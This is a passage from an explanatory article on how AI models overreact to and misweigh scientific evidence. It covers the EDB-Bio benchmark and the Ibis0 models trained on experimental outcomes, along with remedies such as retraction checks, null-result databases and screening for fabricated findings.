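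Overreaction compounds when a model reads several papers. In the earlier example, four positive papers justified 90% confidence in a claim. A model with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would use a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 3 for each paper and reach 99.9% confidence.

The models also misjudged which experiments were relevant. In the drug data, they all gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. Most gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome, which are only indirectly relevant to a single gene.

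### Training on the results of experiments

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 on cases with known outcomes, rewarding it for probabilities close to what happened. They call the resulting models Ibis0. The version with the best rankings reached an AUC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.177, but it still overreacted strongly, with a $\beta$ of 0.41. The $\beta$ of 0.89 came from a different version. So a model can make good forecasts overall and still respond badly to individual results.

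The team also trained a model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the drug data but only 26% on genetic variants. The right general level of confidence carried over to the new field, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the right level of confidence may be an artifact, because half of the hypotheses in each field were true.

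The paper claims that Ibis0 gets about 2.5 times as much information from each experiment as the best leading model when it chooses which experiment to look at next. But Igoe and colleagues used a version of Ibis0 to measure how much information every method gained, which favors a method that uses Ibis0's own beliefs to choose. When they measured how fast belief moved toward the truth instead, the method needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. When the team simply asked Ibis0 to pick an experiment, it did no better than the other models.

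EDB-Bio presents evidence as short, standardized results and omits who ran each study, how well they designed it, and whether anybody repeated it. The benchmark therefore measures how models weigh numbers from related experiments, and a model could do well on it without being able to recognize a badly run study. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the same approach to study how models respond to details of method and conflicts of interest.

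### Remedies at each stage

Developers could start by removing or labeling retracted papers in the training data. Crossref, an organization that registers scholarly publications, already distributes retraction records that software can read. This would take little work, but nobody seems to have measured whether training a model on labeled papers makes it less likely to rely on the retracted ones. It also cannot help with papers that journals retract after training ends.

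A system can solve that problem by checking each paper's retraction status when citing it. In Gracia's random sample of 397 retracted papers, the research catalog OpenAlex marked 392 as retracted. But the sample came from Retraction Watch's list, and Ivan Oransky, the site's co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that he does not consider the list comprehensive. Publishers mark retractions in different ways, and copies of a paper can remain unmarked on preprint servers. Checking at the time of citation would still catch most of the famous cases in these tests.

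Labeling a paper is usually better than hiding it, because a finding from a plagiarized paper may be sound, and a historian of medicine may need the 1998 vaccine article. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude or clearly flag retracted work, and that general chatbots say it has been retracted.

Checking only the cited paper also misses claims that have already spread to other papers. Gracia found that 53% of retracted papers in the sample had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 such citations that the AI reader could confirm, none mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. These are only examples, because too few citations passed the study's quality check to give a rate. If a review depends on a retracted trial, the software has to follow the review's references to find out, because a label on the trial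 alone does not flag the review.

Even a system that caught every retraction would miss most unreliable papers. Thelwall and colleagues' combined list of retracted and questioned papers had about 57,000 entries. The screening study in the BMJ found more than four times that number in cancer research alone that resembled paper-mill products. Papers are also seldom retracted when their findings fail to replicate. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory in psychology that self-control is a limited resource and runs down with use. A large test by many laboratories found little support for it in 2016, but the earlier positive papers remain in the journals, and a retraction check would not flag them.

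Chauhan proposes searchable databases of null results so that systems can find contrary evidence, and wants developers to disclose what their collections of papers contain. The databases would address the cause of the problem, but scientists would have to write up their null results, and many have little reason to spend time on that.

To detect fabricated material, a system can check whether a disease or laboratory test appears in an established reference work. Alber and colleagues screened their models' output against a database of accepted medical relationships and caught about 92% of the harmful content. Such a check would probably have caught bixonimania. But it would flag a real discovery that the reference work does not yet include, and it would miss an invented experiment on a real gene if the result sounded ordinary.

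A tool could help readers recognize weak studies by showing facts next to each claim, such as the type of study, the number of patients or animals, and whether the supporting papers share authors or data. For now it makes sense to leave the grading to the reader, because models extract such facts more accurately than they grade the strength of evidence. Independent support is especially useful to show because it was associated with better agreement in the L1000 comparisons. Oransky and others also want journals to publish peer reviews and critical comments alongside papers, where a model could read them.

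Training on experimental outcomes goes further, because the model can learn which signs of quality matter. Earlier attempts to predict replication had few repeated studies to learn from, whereas automated laboratories can supply tens of thousands of results. But these laboratories mostly run standard tests on cells. The poor transfer between fields in EDB-Bio suggests that a model trained on such tests would learn little about judging surgical trials or psychology experiments, where each new result takes people months or years to produce.
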